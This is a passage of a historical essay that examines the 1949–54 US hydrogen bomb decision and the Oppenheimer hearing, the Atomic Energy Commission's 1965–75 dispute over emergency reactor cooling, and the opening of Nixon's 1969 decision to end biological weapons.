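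Truman's wording supports Schilling, since he announced only that the commission would "continue its work" on atomic weapons of every kind, including the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal had signed partly because the order came with a policy review, which he had hoped to use to block immediate action. The review instead produced NSC-68, which called for a massive military build-up.

In practice, though, the order to investigate was an order to develop the bomb, since the advisory committee had explained that nobody could establish feasibility without building and exploding one. Acheson understood that a successful test would lead quickly to production. He had wanted the recommendation to reserve the decision on production explicitly for the President, but he dropped that paragraph to satisfy Johnson.

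On 1 February Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs had attended a 1946 conference on the Super, and officials feared that he had given away its secrets. On 10 March Truman ended the pause, which had lasted less than six weeks, by secretly approving preparations for production before anyone knew whether the weapon would work. The cautious group might have used the pause to reopen the question, but Truman had forbidden officials and advisers to discuss it in public.

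### The first design fails

The weapon Truman had ordered did not work. It was essentially a cylinder of liquid deuterium that a large atomic bomb would heat in one place. An atomic bomb could not heat the deuterium to the hundreds of millions of degrees needed to ignite it, so the designers planned to add tritium, which fuses at a lower temperature, to start the reaction. The burning then had to spread through the rest of the cylinder.

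Within months, calculations indicated that neither step was likely to work. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated that ignition would take far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. *Igniting the Light Elements* (Fitzpatrick, 1998) describes the supply of nuclear materials as one of several problems that Los Alamos recognised late. According to the chapter *Making Light of the Light Elements*, if the commission sacrificed its atomic bomb programme, the government's reactors could make a few hundred grams of tritium in a few years, but not a few thousand. In November 1950 Dean, by then the commission's chairman, told McMahon's committee that making one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 atomic bombs. Fermi and Ulam meanwhile found that the burning would probably die out, because the deuterium would lose heat faster than the reactions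 produced it.

For *The H-Bomb* (1990), Hirsch and Mathews obtained a secret history of the programme that Hans Bethe, the wartime head of theory at Los Alamos, had written in 1952. Bethe concluded that every important point of the 1946 plan had been wrong. He later told them that the calculations could have been done earlier, since the data already existed, and the physicist Richard Garwin said that the key measurements could also have been made earlier. If Bethe and Garwin are right, an independent assessment in the autumn of 1949 might have shown Truman that the only available design was unsound. It could not have ruled out every other design, and Truman might have gone ahead anyway.

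Ulam and Teller found a workable design in early 1951. Ulam suggested using the shock from one atomic bomb to compress a separate mass of material, and Teller proposed using the bomb's radiation instead. They set out the idea in a joint report on 9 March. Highly compressed deuterium loses its energy more slowly, so the reaction can sustain itself without large amounts of tritium. Los Alamos exploded the first device of this type, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952, releasing energy equal to 10.4 million tons of TNT. The advisory committee's five-year estimate had proved sound, although no member had known of this design when the committee made it.

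### Why opponents changed their minds

Most of the scientists with access to the secret stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb after the new design appeared. Bethe, who had told Los Alamos in February 1950 that developing the weapon was morally wrong and unwise, now joined the effort. Oppenheimer supported the new approach at a meeting in Princeton in June 1951, and later said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

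The design cannot be the whole explanation. Bethe agreed to consult on the project after the Korean War broke out in June 1950, while still hoping that the bomb would prove impossible. Fermi was working on the calculations that year, before the new design existed. Compression also did not answer the moral objection, since a bomb of the new design would kill as many people as one of the old, but it made it more likely that the Soviets would be able to build one too. Bethe had always said that he might work on the weapon if they seemed likely to have it first, and once he knew that it could be built he believed there was a race. For people with his views, the evidence of feasibility mattered more than any argument made in 1949. Others may have concluded that further opposition was useless.

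Participants later disagreed about whether more effort would have produced the design sooner. Bethe attributed it to a series of accidents and to Teller's inspiration, which more staff could not have hurried. Teller called it a natural outgrowth of earlier work, and told the 1954 hearing that the bomb would have come about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had given moral support in 1945. Galison and Bernstein note the irony that Teller's critics praised his genius while he played it down. Bethe and Teller both had a stake in the answer, because it determined whether anyone could blame the cautious group for delay.

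### Livermore and the attempt to postpone the first test

Teller was dissatisfied with Los Alamos even after its work had begun to succeed. He had wanted the first test four to six months earlier than the laboratory did, a date that Bethe thought impossible, and he disliked the choice of project leader. He spent only two weeks there in the six months after mid-October 1951, and campaigned instead for a second weapons laboratory. Supporters thought it a necessary investment in hydrogen bombs, while opponents feared that it would take people and money from Los Alamos. Oppenheimer and Dean were both against it, but the commission gave way and the laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in 1952.

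Livermore contributed little to the first hydrogen bombs. When a popular book of 1954 gave it the credit, Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that his laboratory had developed every successful hydrogen weapon in existence. Fermi put Los Alamos's share of the work at perhaps 95 per cent. The new laboratory mattered more in later years, because it gave the expansionist group a permanent institution with its own staff and budget. Teller promoted the X-ray laser from there in the 1980s.

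The last attempt to stop the weapon came from inside the State Department. In the spring of 1952 Acheson set up a panel on arms control that included Oppenheimer, Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA, with Bundy as its secretary. To Acheson's surprise, its members wanted to put off the Mike test and seek a Soviet agreement to ban all such tests. Bush thought this was the last chance for a simple agreement, since any violation would be detectable. He and Oppenheimer also feared that fallout from the test would help Soviet designers.

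They had a point about the fallout, because a very dense explosion leaves unusual heavy elements in the debris, from which competent chemists can infer the compression that produced them. Hirsch and Mathews report, on Bethe's authority, that British scientists discovered the secret this way from a 1955 Soviet test. Hirsch and Mathews could not establish whether Soviet scientists had done the same with Mike.

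The panel's proposal was better than the 1949 committee's, but it came at a much worse time. The device was nearly ready, the military wanted it, and even Smyth was thinking about how to exploit the test for psychological effect. Acheson would not take up the idea. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement, although he did consider its effect on the presidential election. Galison and Bernstein write that he tried to move the test until after polling day and gave up when advisers called even a short delay wasteful, but Bundy writes that he rejected the suggestion because it would let politics interfere with national security. Los Alamos exploded the device three days before the vote.

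### The hearing of 1954

The cautious group lost the decision in January 1950 but kept its posts, and the bomb's supporters suspected it of obstruction, with some grounds. Los Alamos needed theoretical physicists, and Bradbury complained that Oppenheimer was "neutral" when a word from him could have brought recruits. In late 1950 a panel under Oppenheimer called the Super a long-range project and urged Los Alamos to concentrate on atomic bombs. Strauss compared relying on such advisers to giving an army to a commander who did not want to fight. But the panel's technical judgement was reasonable at the time, because the only design on paper was failing. Dean said that the people doing the work at Los Alamos believed in it.

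In the spring of 1952 several scientists, mostly chemists, wrote to Truman asking him not to reappoint Oppenheimer to the advisory committee. Teller told the FBI that he hoped Oppenheimer would lose all his posts connected with military preparedness, though he did not accuse him of disloyalty. Senior Air Force officials had also turned against Oppenheimer, partly because he had helped write a report that favoured battlefield weapons over strategic bombing. Young and Schilling's *Super Bomb* (2019) treats the hydrogen bomb dispute as part of this wider quarrel about strategic bombing, which continued in other disputes after Truman's decision on the bomb. Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge left the committee in the summer of 1952.

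Strauss became chairman of the commission in July 1953. That November William Borden, who had been McMahon's chief aide, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent, citing among other things his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A security board heard the case in April and May 1954. Teller testified that he would like to see the country's vital interests in hands that he "understood better, and therefore trust more". The commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance at the end of June, with Smyth dissenting.

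Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes Oppenheimer's loss of clearance to his associations with members of the Communist Party. Those associations were real but old. The witness list suggests that the dispute over the bomb also mattered a good deal, since all eight hostile witnesses had supported the bomb in 1949. The board's chairman, Gordon Gray, declared the charge about the hydrogen bomb irrelevant, but he also held that advisers should have a genuine conviction that the country needs "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". Bundy remarks that President Eisenhower would not have met this standard.

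In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision, saying that the commission had violated its own rules. Oppenheimer had died in 1967. Government scientists had long since learned from the hearing that unwelcome advice could end their careers, although nobody can measure how much advice it suppressed.

### The trouble with a story of two camps

The hearing also shaped later histories. Galison and Bernstein complain that historians relied too heavily on its transcript, in which witnesses for and against Oppenheimer look like two groups that had opposed each other since 1945. In letters, minutes and diaries from the time, they found that most of the leading scientists had changed sides at least once.

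| Scientist | During the war | After Hiroshima | 1947 to mid-1949 | Winter of 1949–50 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | Reluctantly for | Against | Accepted the 1951 design |
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, if the Soviets also refrained | Worked on it from 1950 |
| Lawrence | For | Against | Paid it little attention | For | For |
| Arthur Compton | For | Against | For | For | Asked for a halt to tests in 1954 |
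| Bethe | No objection | No objection | No objection | Against | Worked on it |
| Teller | For | For | For | For | For |

Scientists' views on the Super changed mostly in response to events. The destruction of Hiroshima turned the wartime scientific panel so strongly against the weapon that Compton, summarising its view, wrote that its members would prefer defeat in war to a victory won with it. When talks on international control failed at the end of 1946, several of them returned to supporting it. The Soviet test then divided the scientists, and the Korean War and the new design reunited most of them.

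Their evidence is convincing on the years before and after, but two factions did work against each other from October 1949 to January 1950. The witnesses of 1954 divided largely along the same line, although five people who had supported the bomb, including Bradbury and the mathematician John von Neumann, testified for Oppenheimer. Membership was most fluid just before the decision, when Fermi and Rabi could switch sides in a day. Bundy thinks Oppenheimer's disgust with the lobbying by Teller, Lawrence and Strauss helped push him into a flat opposition that was both logically weak and politically unappealing. Oppenheimer said in 1957 that going along with Conant had been a mistake.

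### Whether waiting would have cost much

Strauss believed that Truman had acted only just in time. He wrote that if the United States had begun after the first successful Soviet test, there was no reason to think it would have had time to catch up. Herbert York, a physicist and Livermore's first director, examined this claim in *The Advisors* (1976) and rejected it.

York compared the two countries' test records. The Soviet Union announced a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, nine months after Mike, but American analysis of the fallout, which Bethe supervised, showed that it was not a true one. The United States tested a bomb that a plane could carry in March 1954, and the Soviets exploded their first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. York concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, they could have built their own weapons in time to match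 the Soviet programme. He thought their much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected them in the meantime. One American atomic bomb, tested two weeks after Mike, was about forty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. York also thought the Soviets would very probably have built their weapon much later if Mike had not prompted them.

Bundy accepts the technical case but not the political one. He argues that no president could have renounced the weapon unilaterally and then survived politically after news of an apparent Soviet breakthrough. This objection is strong against the majority annex but weak against Fermi and Rabi, whose plan would have let the President resume work as soon as the Soviets refused the pledge or broke it.

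York's timetable also depends on how the 1951 design came about. A team starting in 1953 could probably have found it quickly if it was a natural next step, as Teller said, but nobody can say when a late starter would have found it if it was as accidental as Bethe believed. York's conclusion therefore fits Teller's account of the discovery better than that of Oppenheimer's ally Bethe. York also knew the Soviet test dates, which nobody in Washington knew in January 1950, so his argument is better evidence that waiting carried little danger than that Truman should have known this.

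Going ahead also had harmful consequences, including one that the advisory committee had predicted. The March 1954 test was nearly twice as powerful as expected, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. After protests around the world, Eisenhower told his advisers in May that other countries would go on thinking "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" unless the United States sought a halt to testing. Strauss, the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs all opposed a halt, and Eisenhower reluctantly gave up the idea on 23 June, a few days before the commission ruled on Oppenheimer.

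## Reactor safety at the US Atomic Energy Commission, 1965–75

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. According to J. Samuel Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), regulation received much less of the agency's attention and money than promotion and nuclear weapons did. Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over reactor licensing. The NRC sponsored the book, but he writes that it placed no restrictions on him, and he often criticises the AEC.

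The agency's structure made its conflict of interest worse. Its five commissioners promoted reactors and also made the final decisions on licensing them. The regulatory staff had to judge whether a reactor was safe, but much of the research it needed came from the Division of Reactor Development and Technology, whose main job was to develop new reactors. Milton Shaw, an engineer with a reputation as an autocrat, ran that division. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency, wanted new reactors and quick licences.

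This mattered less while reactors were few and small. But American utilities ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967. According to the NRC's short history (2010), many of the new designs would produce 800 to 1,000 megawatts of electricity, when operators had experience only with plants of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload rose by about 600 per cent.

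### Whether the water would reach the core

A large power reactor of the time held about a hundred tons of uranium in tens of thousands of thin metal rods. Water flowing between the rods carried off their heat to make electricity and kept their metal walls, the cladding, at about 600°F (315°C). If a large pipe broke, the high-pressure water would rush out, much of it as steam. Losing the water would stop the chain reaction, but radioactive decay would still produce enough heat to melt the fuel. Each new plant therefore had an emergency core cooling system to refill the reactor with water within a minute or so.

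Nobody knew whether this water would reach the core in time. Escaping steam might push it back, and the overheated rods might swell and block the channels between them. At high temperatures, the zirconium in the rods' cladding would react with steam, giving off more heat and flammable hydrogen and leaving the cladding brittle. If the rods then shattered, the core could collapse into a heap that water could not cool. Engineers had never seen such an accident in a large reactor, so they relied on computer programs that greatly simplified the physics.

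Until 1966 the agency assumed that the strong containment building around a reactor would keep even a melted core from doing much harm outside the plant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviewed plans for new plants, then came to doubt this while considering two large reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York. Experts realised that the molten core of a reactor that large might break through the containment.

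*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) quotes a later account by Alvin Weinberg, the long-time director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, of how this changed the argument. Until then the agency could say that the worst accident would release nothing. Now it had to say that a disaster was possible but too unlikely to matter. It had no reliable way to estimate the likelihood, but it did have estimates of the damage. A 1957 study had estimated 3,400 deaths in the worst case. A mid-1960s update, which allowed for larger reactors, raised this to perhaps 45,000, and the agency did not publish the update.

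The advisory committee drafted a letter about core melting, and the Commission responded by setting up a task force under William Ergen, a safety expert from Oak Ridge. Six of its other members came from industry and five from institutions that the Commission funded, so its assessment was not independent. Ergen warned that the task force's report might be too optimistic. In the report, published in October 1967, the task force conceded that a melted core could breach the containment, but it expressed confidence in existing emergency cooling and suggested only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could survive a meltdown. The Commission used the least informative of several draft press releases.

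The advisory committee complained that the task force had avoided its main question and kept asking for a vigorous research programme. But neither the committee nor the regulatory staff wanted to stop construction of new plants in the meantime. This probably weakened their position, because the Commission could get its reactors approved without paying for the research.

### Shaw, the breeder and the missing tests

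The Commission's favourite project was the breeder, a reactor that turns common uranium into plutonium and so makes more fuel than it consumes. Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman from 1961 to 1971, called it "a priority national goal". By the late 1960s the Vietnam War and new social programmes were straining the federal budget, and White House budget officials would not approve the increases in safety research that the Commission wanted. They asked why the research should grow when the Commission was already licensing reactors as safe.

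Shaw decided to protect the breeder programme. Spending on the safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Safety work on the breeder received $7 million in fiscal year 1970, roughly the amount cut from yearly safety spending on ordinary reactors. Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, also found that between 1965 and 1968 the agency had left unspent, or used for other purposes, $12 million that Congress had approved for reactor safety.

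*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter written soon after these events for the book *Advice and Dissent*, accuses Shaw of sabotaging the safety programme. Walker thinks Shaw was doing what the commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted, and that only an order from the Commission would have changed his budget. Walker is more convincing about the funding. If he is right, replacing Shaw alone would not have restored the funds.

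The most important delay was to the Loss-of-Fluid Test, a small reactor in Idaho that researchers planned to subject to a real loss of coolant. In 1967 they expected to finish the tests by September 1972. By early 1970 they did not expect to begin the final series until late 1974. Funding problems contributed, but so did poor management by the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, and the Commission's decision in 1967 to change the purpose of the tests, which meant redesigning the reactor. Shaw also insisted on strict quality standards, though Phillips argued that they made little sense for a reactor built to undergo an accident.

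### What the Idaho tests showed

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four preliminary tests on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for the core of a power reactor. They heated the model electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. High steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break.

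The model was smaller than a real reactor and had only one loop of piping, where commercial plants had two to four. Emergency water that might have reached a real core by another route could only flow out of the break. The tests therefore did not establish that emergency cooling would fail in a power plant, but they showed that the engineers' methods of prediction could be badly wrong, and the agency was using such methods to license plants.

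Results from Oak Ridge added to the doubts. Manufacturers said cladding would survive up to 2,700°F (about 1,480°C), but the laboratory found it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Industry tests had suggested that the rods would swell by no more than 60 per cent, but Oak Ridge found the swelling could exceed 100 per cent.

Harold Price, the agency's director of regulation, gave the problem to a group under his technical adviser, Stephen Hanauer. Hanauer soon learned that the contractor had dismantled the Idaho model to build a better one, that there was no money to reassemble it, and that eight of the twelve researchers on the supporting work were due to lose their jobs. Meanwhile, the Commission tried to keep the results secret, at first even from the Joint Committee. Two committee members heard about them on a visit to Idaho, and the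 *Washington Post* published the story on 26 May 1971.

On 19 June, before Hanauer's group had finished its work, the Commission announced interim rules for emergency cooling. The rules limited the cladding to 2,300°F (1,260°C) in an accident and allowed no more than 1 per cent of it to react with water or steam. Manufacturers also had to assume that the emergency water injected while the original coolant was still escaping would be lost. Some plants would have to reduce their power slightly, by an estimated 7 or 8 per cent at two reactors in Florida.

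Walker argues that the Commission hurried for political reasons. More than fifty applications were waiting, the Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on licensing delays, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder. The haste made matters worse. In December 1971 the board considering a licence for Indian Point 2 said it could not rely on the interim rules. The Commission called a single national hearing to avoid having the same argument at every plant.

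### The hearings of 1972–73

The hearing opened in January 1972 before a board of the Commission's own employees. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The coalition got its technical case from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, did much of the questioning, and Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, did the technical analysis. Neither was a reactor engineer. When they visited Oak Ridge in November 1971, they were surprised that its experts largely agreed with them.

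The Commission was damaged most by its own documents. It released internal memoranda under threat of a lawsuit, and staff mailed out others in unmarked envelopes. One, dated 1 June 1971, was by Morris Rosen, who headed the staff branch that assessed how reactor systems would perform, and his deputy, Robert Colmar. Before the interim rules came out, they had warned that nobody could predict emergency cooling well enough to use the predictions as a basis for licensing plants. Colmar called the rules "a triumph of hope over reason" at the hearing.

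Other witnesses were more reluctant. When the coalition's lawyer, Myron Cherry, asked whether any members of Hanauer's group could not personally support the official testimony, Norman Lauben raised his hand. Hanauer disagreed with Lauben, but admitted under questioning that Lauben understood the disputed point better than he did. Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, had submitted bland written testimony, but on the stand he said that many colleagues shared his doubts. When someone challenged him, he read out the names of 28 of them.

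Several witnesses had reason to be careful. An agency lawyer accidentally handed Ford a list of hints for the agency's witnesses, which included "Never disagree with established policy." Rosen lost his post early in 1972 and became an adviser, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the Idaho contractor, testified that Shaw's office had made his laboratory cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" but said he was only keeping speculation out of official reports. Haire later lost that post, though officials denied that this was a reprisal.

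Although others at the top wanted silence, James Schlesinger, who had replaced Seaborg as chairman in 1971, asked Weinberg to tell Oak Ridge staff to give their views fully. Weinberg did so, and wrote back that the laboratories should have helped to draft the rules. Schlesinger got much of his information from the people whose work he needed to check. His staff assured him that the scientific basis for the rules was sound, and he later learned that it was in doubt.

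Shaw testified that the interim rules were adequate and that no important data were missing, but he could not name the documents he had consulted or answer basic questions about the experiments he relied on. The trade paper *Nucleonics Week* reported that the coalition had "verbally floored" him.

By the NRC's count, the hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The commissioners announced the final rules on 28 December 1973. They lowered the temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and allowed steam to oxidise no more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point. These limits became section 50.46 of the federal reactor regulations. Manufacturers had opposed stricter rules, and most had wanted looser ones. The commissioners essentially adopted the changes proposed by the staff, which Kendall called largely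 "cosmetic".

The critics failed to persuade the Commission to stop issuing licences until it had better evidence. In the autumn of 1972, while the hearings were still under way, the Commission told local boards to set the cooling question aside and go ahead with licensing seventeen plants. It also refused a request to shut down or restrict twenty plants that relied on the interim rules. A federal appeals court upheld that refusal in May 1975, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

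### Weinberg, Shaw and the end of the Commission

Weinberg lost his post in 1973, after eighteen years as director of Oak Ridge. In his memoir, *The First Nuclear Era*, he recalled that Chet Holifield, a senior member of the Joint Committee and a champion of the breeder, had told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg and Shaw were also at odds over the breeder's design, since Oak Ridge had been developing one fuelled with molten salt and Shaw backed one cooled by liquid sodium. It is hard to say how much of Weinberg's removal was due to his safety warnings and how much to this contest over money and control.

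Shaw lost power in 1973. In May 1972 Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, whose state included Oak Ridge, had tried to take safety research away from Shaw's division, but Schlesinger and senior members of the Joint Committee defended Shaw and the attempt failed. In January 1973 Nixon moved Schlesinger to the CIA, and Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist, replaced him as chairman. In mid-May, with help from new members of the Joint Committee, she pushed through much the same change Baker had sought. Shaw kept the breeder programme, but Ray gave all research on the safety of conventional reactors to Herbert Kouts, a former chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. A few weeks later she demanded Shaw's resignation.

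The scientific evidence had changed little between the two attempts. The second succeeded because Ray's arrival gave the cautious group a sponsor with the power to reorganise the agency. The hearings had already helped by making Shaw hard to defend.

*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* objected that this did not address the main problem, which was that the same commissioners still both promoted and regulated reactors. Congress addressed that problem in the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on 11 October 1974. The Act divided the Commission into the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration, and both began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Administration later became part of the Department of Energy.

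The Act gave the cautious group its separate regulator at a time when people who wanted more reactors also had reasons to create one. Critics had long compared the old arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse. Nixon had asked for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, partly because he hoped it would license reactors faster.

### Three Mile Island and the complaint about delay

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators did not realise that they were losing coolant and cut the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped.

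The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island suggests that both sides in the dispute of 1970–73 had focused on the wrong danger by arguing mainly about the sudden break of a large pipe. General Electric had pointed out in the 1960s that small mishaps could lead to serious accidents, but it had also wanted the agency to rely less on containment, which protected the public in 1979. Wellock describes a study that might have corrected the emphasis. In 1972 the Commission hired Norman Rasmussen of MIT to estimate the chance of a major accident, largely hoping to reassure the public. Officials expected about one in a million. The draft of August 1974 instead put the chance of a core-melt accident at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, and found that small leaks and human error contributed most of the risk.

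The NRC had existed for four years when the Three Mile Island accident happened, so separating regulation from promotion had not been enough to prevent it. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and warned operators. After the accident, the agency introduced stricter operator training, placed at least two inspectors at every site and set up an office to study operating data. The old Commission might have made some of these changes after such an accident, but it would also have had a breeder programme to protect.

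Walker says the questions about emergency cooling eventually turned out to be resolvable, given time, money and effort. This supports the regulatory staff's view that the designs had no fundamental flaw, but it does not justify the Commission's decision to license plants first and do much of the research afterwards, because nobody knew in 1971 how the research would turn out.

Reactor licensing was already slowing when the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The average review of a construction permit grew from about a year in 1965 to more than eighteen months in 1970. Moving regulation to the separate NRC therefore did not create the delays, though critics have some grounds for complaining that a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power has little reason to hurry. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a 2026 report by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues for the Energy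 Innovation Reform Project, traces five decades of attempts to reform the NRC, including a "near-death experience" in the 1990s. Utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, before Three Mile Island, so the stricter rules that followed the accident cannot have started the collapse in orders. After a pause, the NRC granted full-power licences to more than forty reactors in the 1980s.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within eighteen months. The following month he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic appointee and former chairman. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* notes that no president had dismissed a sitting commissioner before. The 1974 Act separated the regulator from the agency that promoted reactors, but the regulator is still part of a government that wants more reactors.

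## The end of the American biological weapons programme, 1969–70

When President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, the United States had a working arsenal of them, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had formally asked to keep it. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, had requested the review behind the decision, though his own department owned the weapons. None of the cautious groups in the earlier cases had started with a sponsor of that rank.

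### The arsenal and its critics

The Army had run the programme since the Second World War. It developed disease agents at Fort Detrick in Maryland, produced them at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, and tested weapons at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and elsewhere. According to Jonathan Tucker's *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), by the late 1960s it had stockpiled two kinds of bacteria meant to kill (anthrax and tularemia), three microbes meant to make people too ill to fight, and two toxins (poisons made by living things). The Army also kept wheat rust for destroying crops.

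The weapons had done well in trials. In 1964 an attack bomber flew twenty night tests over the Pacific, releasing bacteria upwind of caged monkeys on tugboats. The largest cloud was 32 miles long and travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

Much of the public criticism was about chemicals. In 1968 an open-air nerve gas test at Dugway went wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep, and American forces in Vietnam were using tear gas and herbicides. But people usually spoke of "chemical and biological warfare" as one subject, so the germ programme shared the blame. Secrecy drew more criticism. According to the chronology CBW Events, the *New York Times* complained in April 1969 that nobody had been able to work out since 1964 what the government was spending on these weapons, because it scattered the research money through the defence budget under vague headings. Representative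 Richard McCarthy of New York was asking whether the country planned to answer a germ attack in kind.

Congress also restricted the open-air testing, transport and procurement of biological agents, in a law approved on 19 November 1969 and cited in the Under Secretaries Committee's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). The law came too late to have prompted Nixon's review, but it suggests that the programme would have been harder to run even if he had kept it.

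### Memorandum 59 and the written options

Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, on 30 April 1969. He expected criticism of the chemical and biological programmes to grow and recommended that the National Security Council study them immediately. Morton Halperin, by then on Kissinger's staff, supported the request a week later, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, a guide to the declassified papers (Wampler, 2001).

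On 28 May Kissinger issued National Security Study Memorandum 59, which gave the State and Defense departments, the CIA, the science adviser and the arms control agency a common set of questions about the foreign threat, the uses of the weapons, testing, stockpiles and research. They also had to consider whether the United States should ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), Nixon said that there had been no such review in over fifteen years.

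An interagency group under Ronald Spiers of the State Department wrote the answer. The Pentagon was late with its part, so Kissinger extended the deadline to 5 October. The summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that Laird watched his department's work closely. He wanted the views of its various offices included and his staff to consult him as they drafted.

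Meanwhile the President's Science Advisory Committee had finished a separate study and recommended renouncing offensive biological warfare, ending procurement and destroying the stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, sent Kissinger these findings on 22 October with his endorsement. DuBridge had also advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but this time he attended the meeting where the President heard the arguments.

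Spiers's group set out the options, with the case for and against each. Kissinger's staff then summarised them and noted each agency's position. The paper that went to Nixon had four options on biological weapons.

| Option | Support | Council staff's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a full capability, including lethal weapons | Joint Chiefs | Unacceptable political cost, with no military gain to offset it |
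| Keep only incapacitating weapons | No agency, except possibly the Joint Chiefs | Useful only for striking first at a poorly defended enemy |
| Research for both offence and defence | No agency, except possibly the Joint Chiefs | High political cost, doubtful offensive value |
| Research for defence only | Laird's office and every agency except the Joint Chiefs | The threat did not require an actual weapon |

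An agency could not stay vague under this procedure. The National Security Council staff's October summary listed the Joint Chiefs as only "possibly" in favour of a full capability. When senior officials met to review the paper on 30 October, Kissinger asked the chiefs' representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, whether this was their position, and he said yes. The minutes, in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), also show that Spiers admitted the State Department had no formal position yet, because the Secretary of State, William Rogers, had not considered the question. State officials would advise him to oppose the chiefs.

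Kissinger then asked for a case in which the United States would use an incapacitating germ first. Vannoy suggested attacking an island with an agent that would cause a high fever that began within two to four days and lasted a week or ten days. Vincent McRae of the science adviser's office said there was little data on how well this would work. Kissinger asked why anyone would need germs in a war that had already gone nuclear. Vannoy said it would depend on how much destruction one wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether they could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy answered that the population could be prepared.

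His better argument was that a strict nuclear arms agreement might leave the United States facing a strong Soviet biological weapons capability with nothing to match it. Kissinger expected the chiefs to raise this with Nixon, but it does not appear in the minutes of the later council meeting.

The review also treated what the Soviets could build and what the United States should do about it as separate questions, which Truman had not done when deciding on the hydrogen bomb. American intelligence on Soviet biological weapons was very limited in 1969, but the council staff argued that answering a germ attack in kind would achieve little whatever the Soviets had. The victims would have to detect the attack, organise a counterattack, and then wait for the target population to fall ill. Nixon could therefore decide without first knowing what weapons the Soviets had.

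The procedure still left a good deal of power with the people who ran it. Kissinger's staff wrote the summary, and he attached his own recommendation to limit the programme to defensive research. The options and arguments also came from inside the government, so an outsider needed access to the process to influence it.

### Meselson's route to Kissinger

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had access to the administration through his friend Kissinger. He had visited Fort Detrick in 1963 as a consultant to the arms control agency. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls an officer there telling him that the Army made anthrax because it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason not to make it. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so a cheap strategic weapon would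 mainly help others. He told PBS's *Plague War* that "cheap" was relative, since the American programme had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and employed thousands of technical staff.

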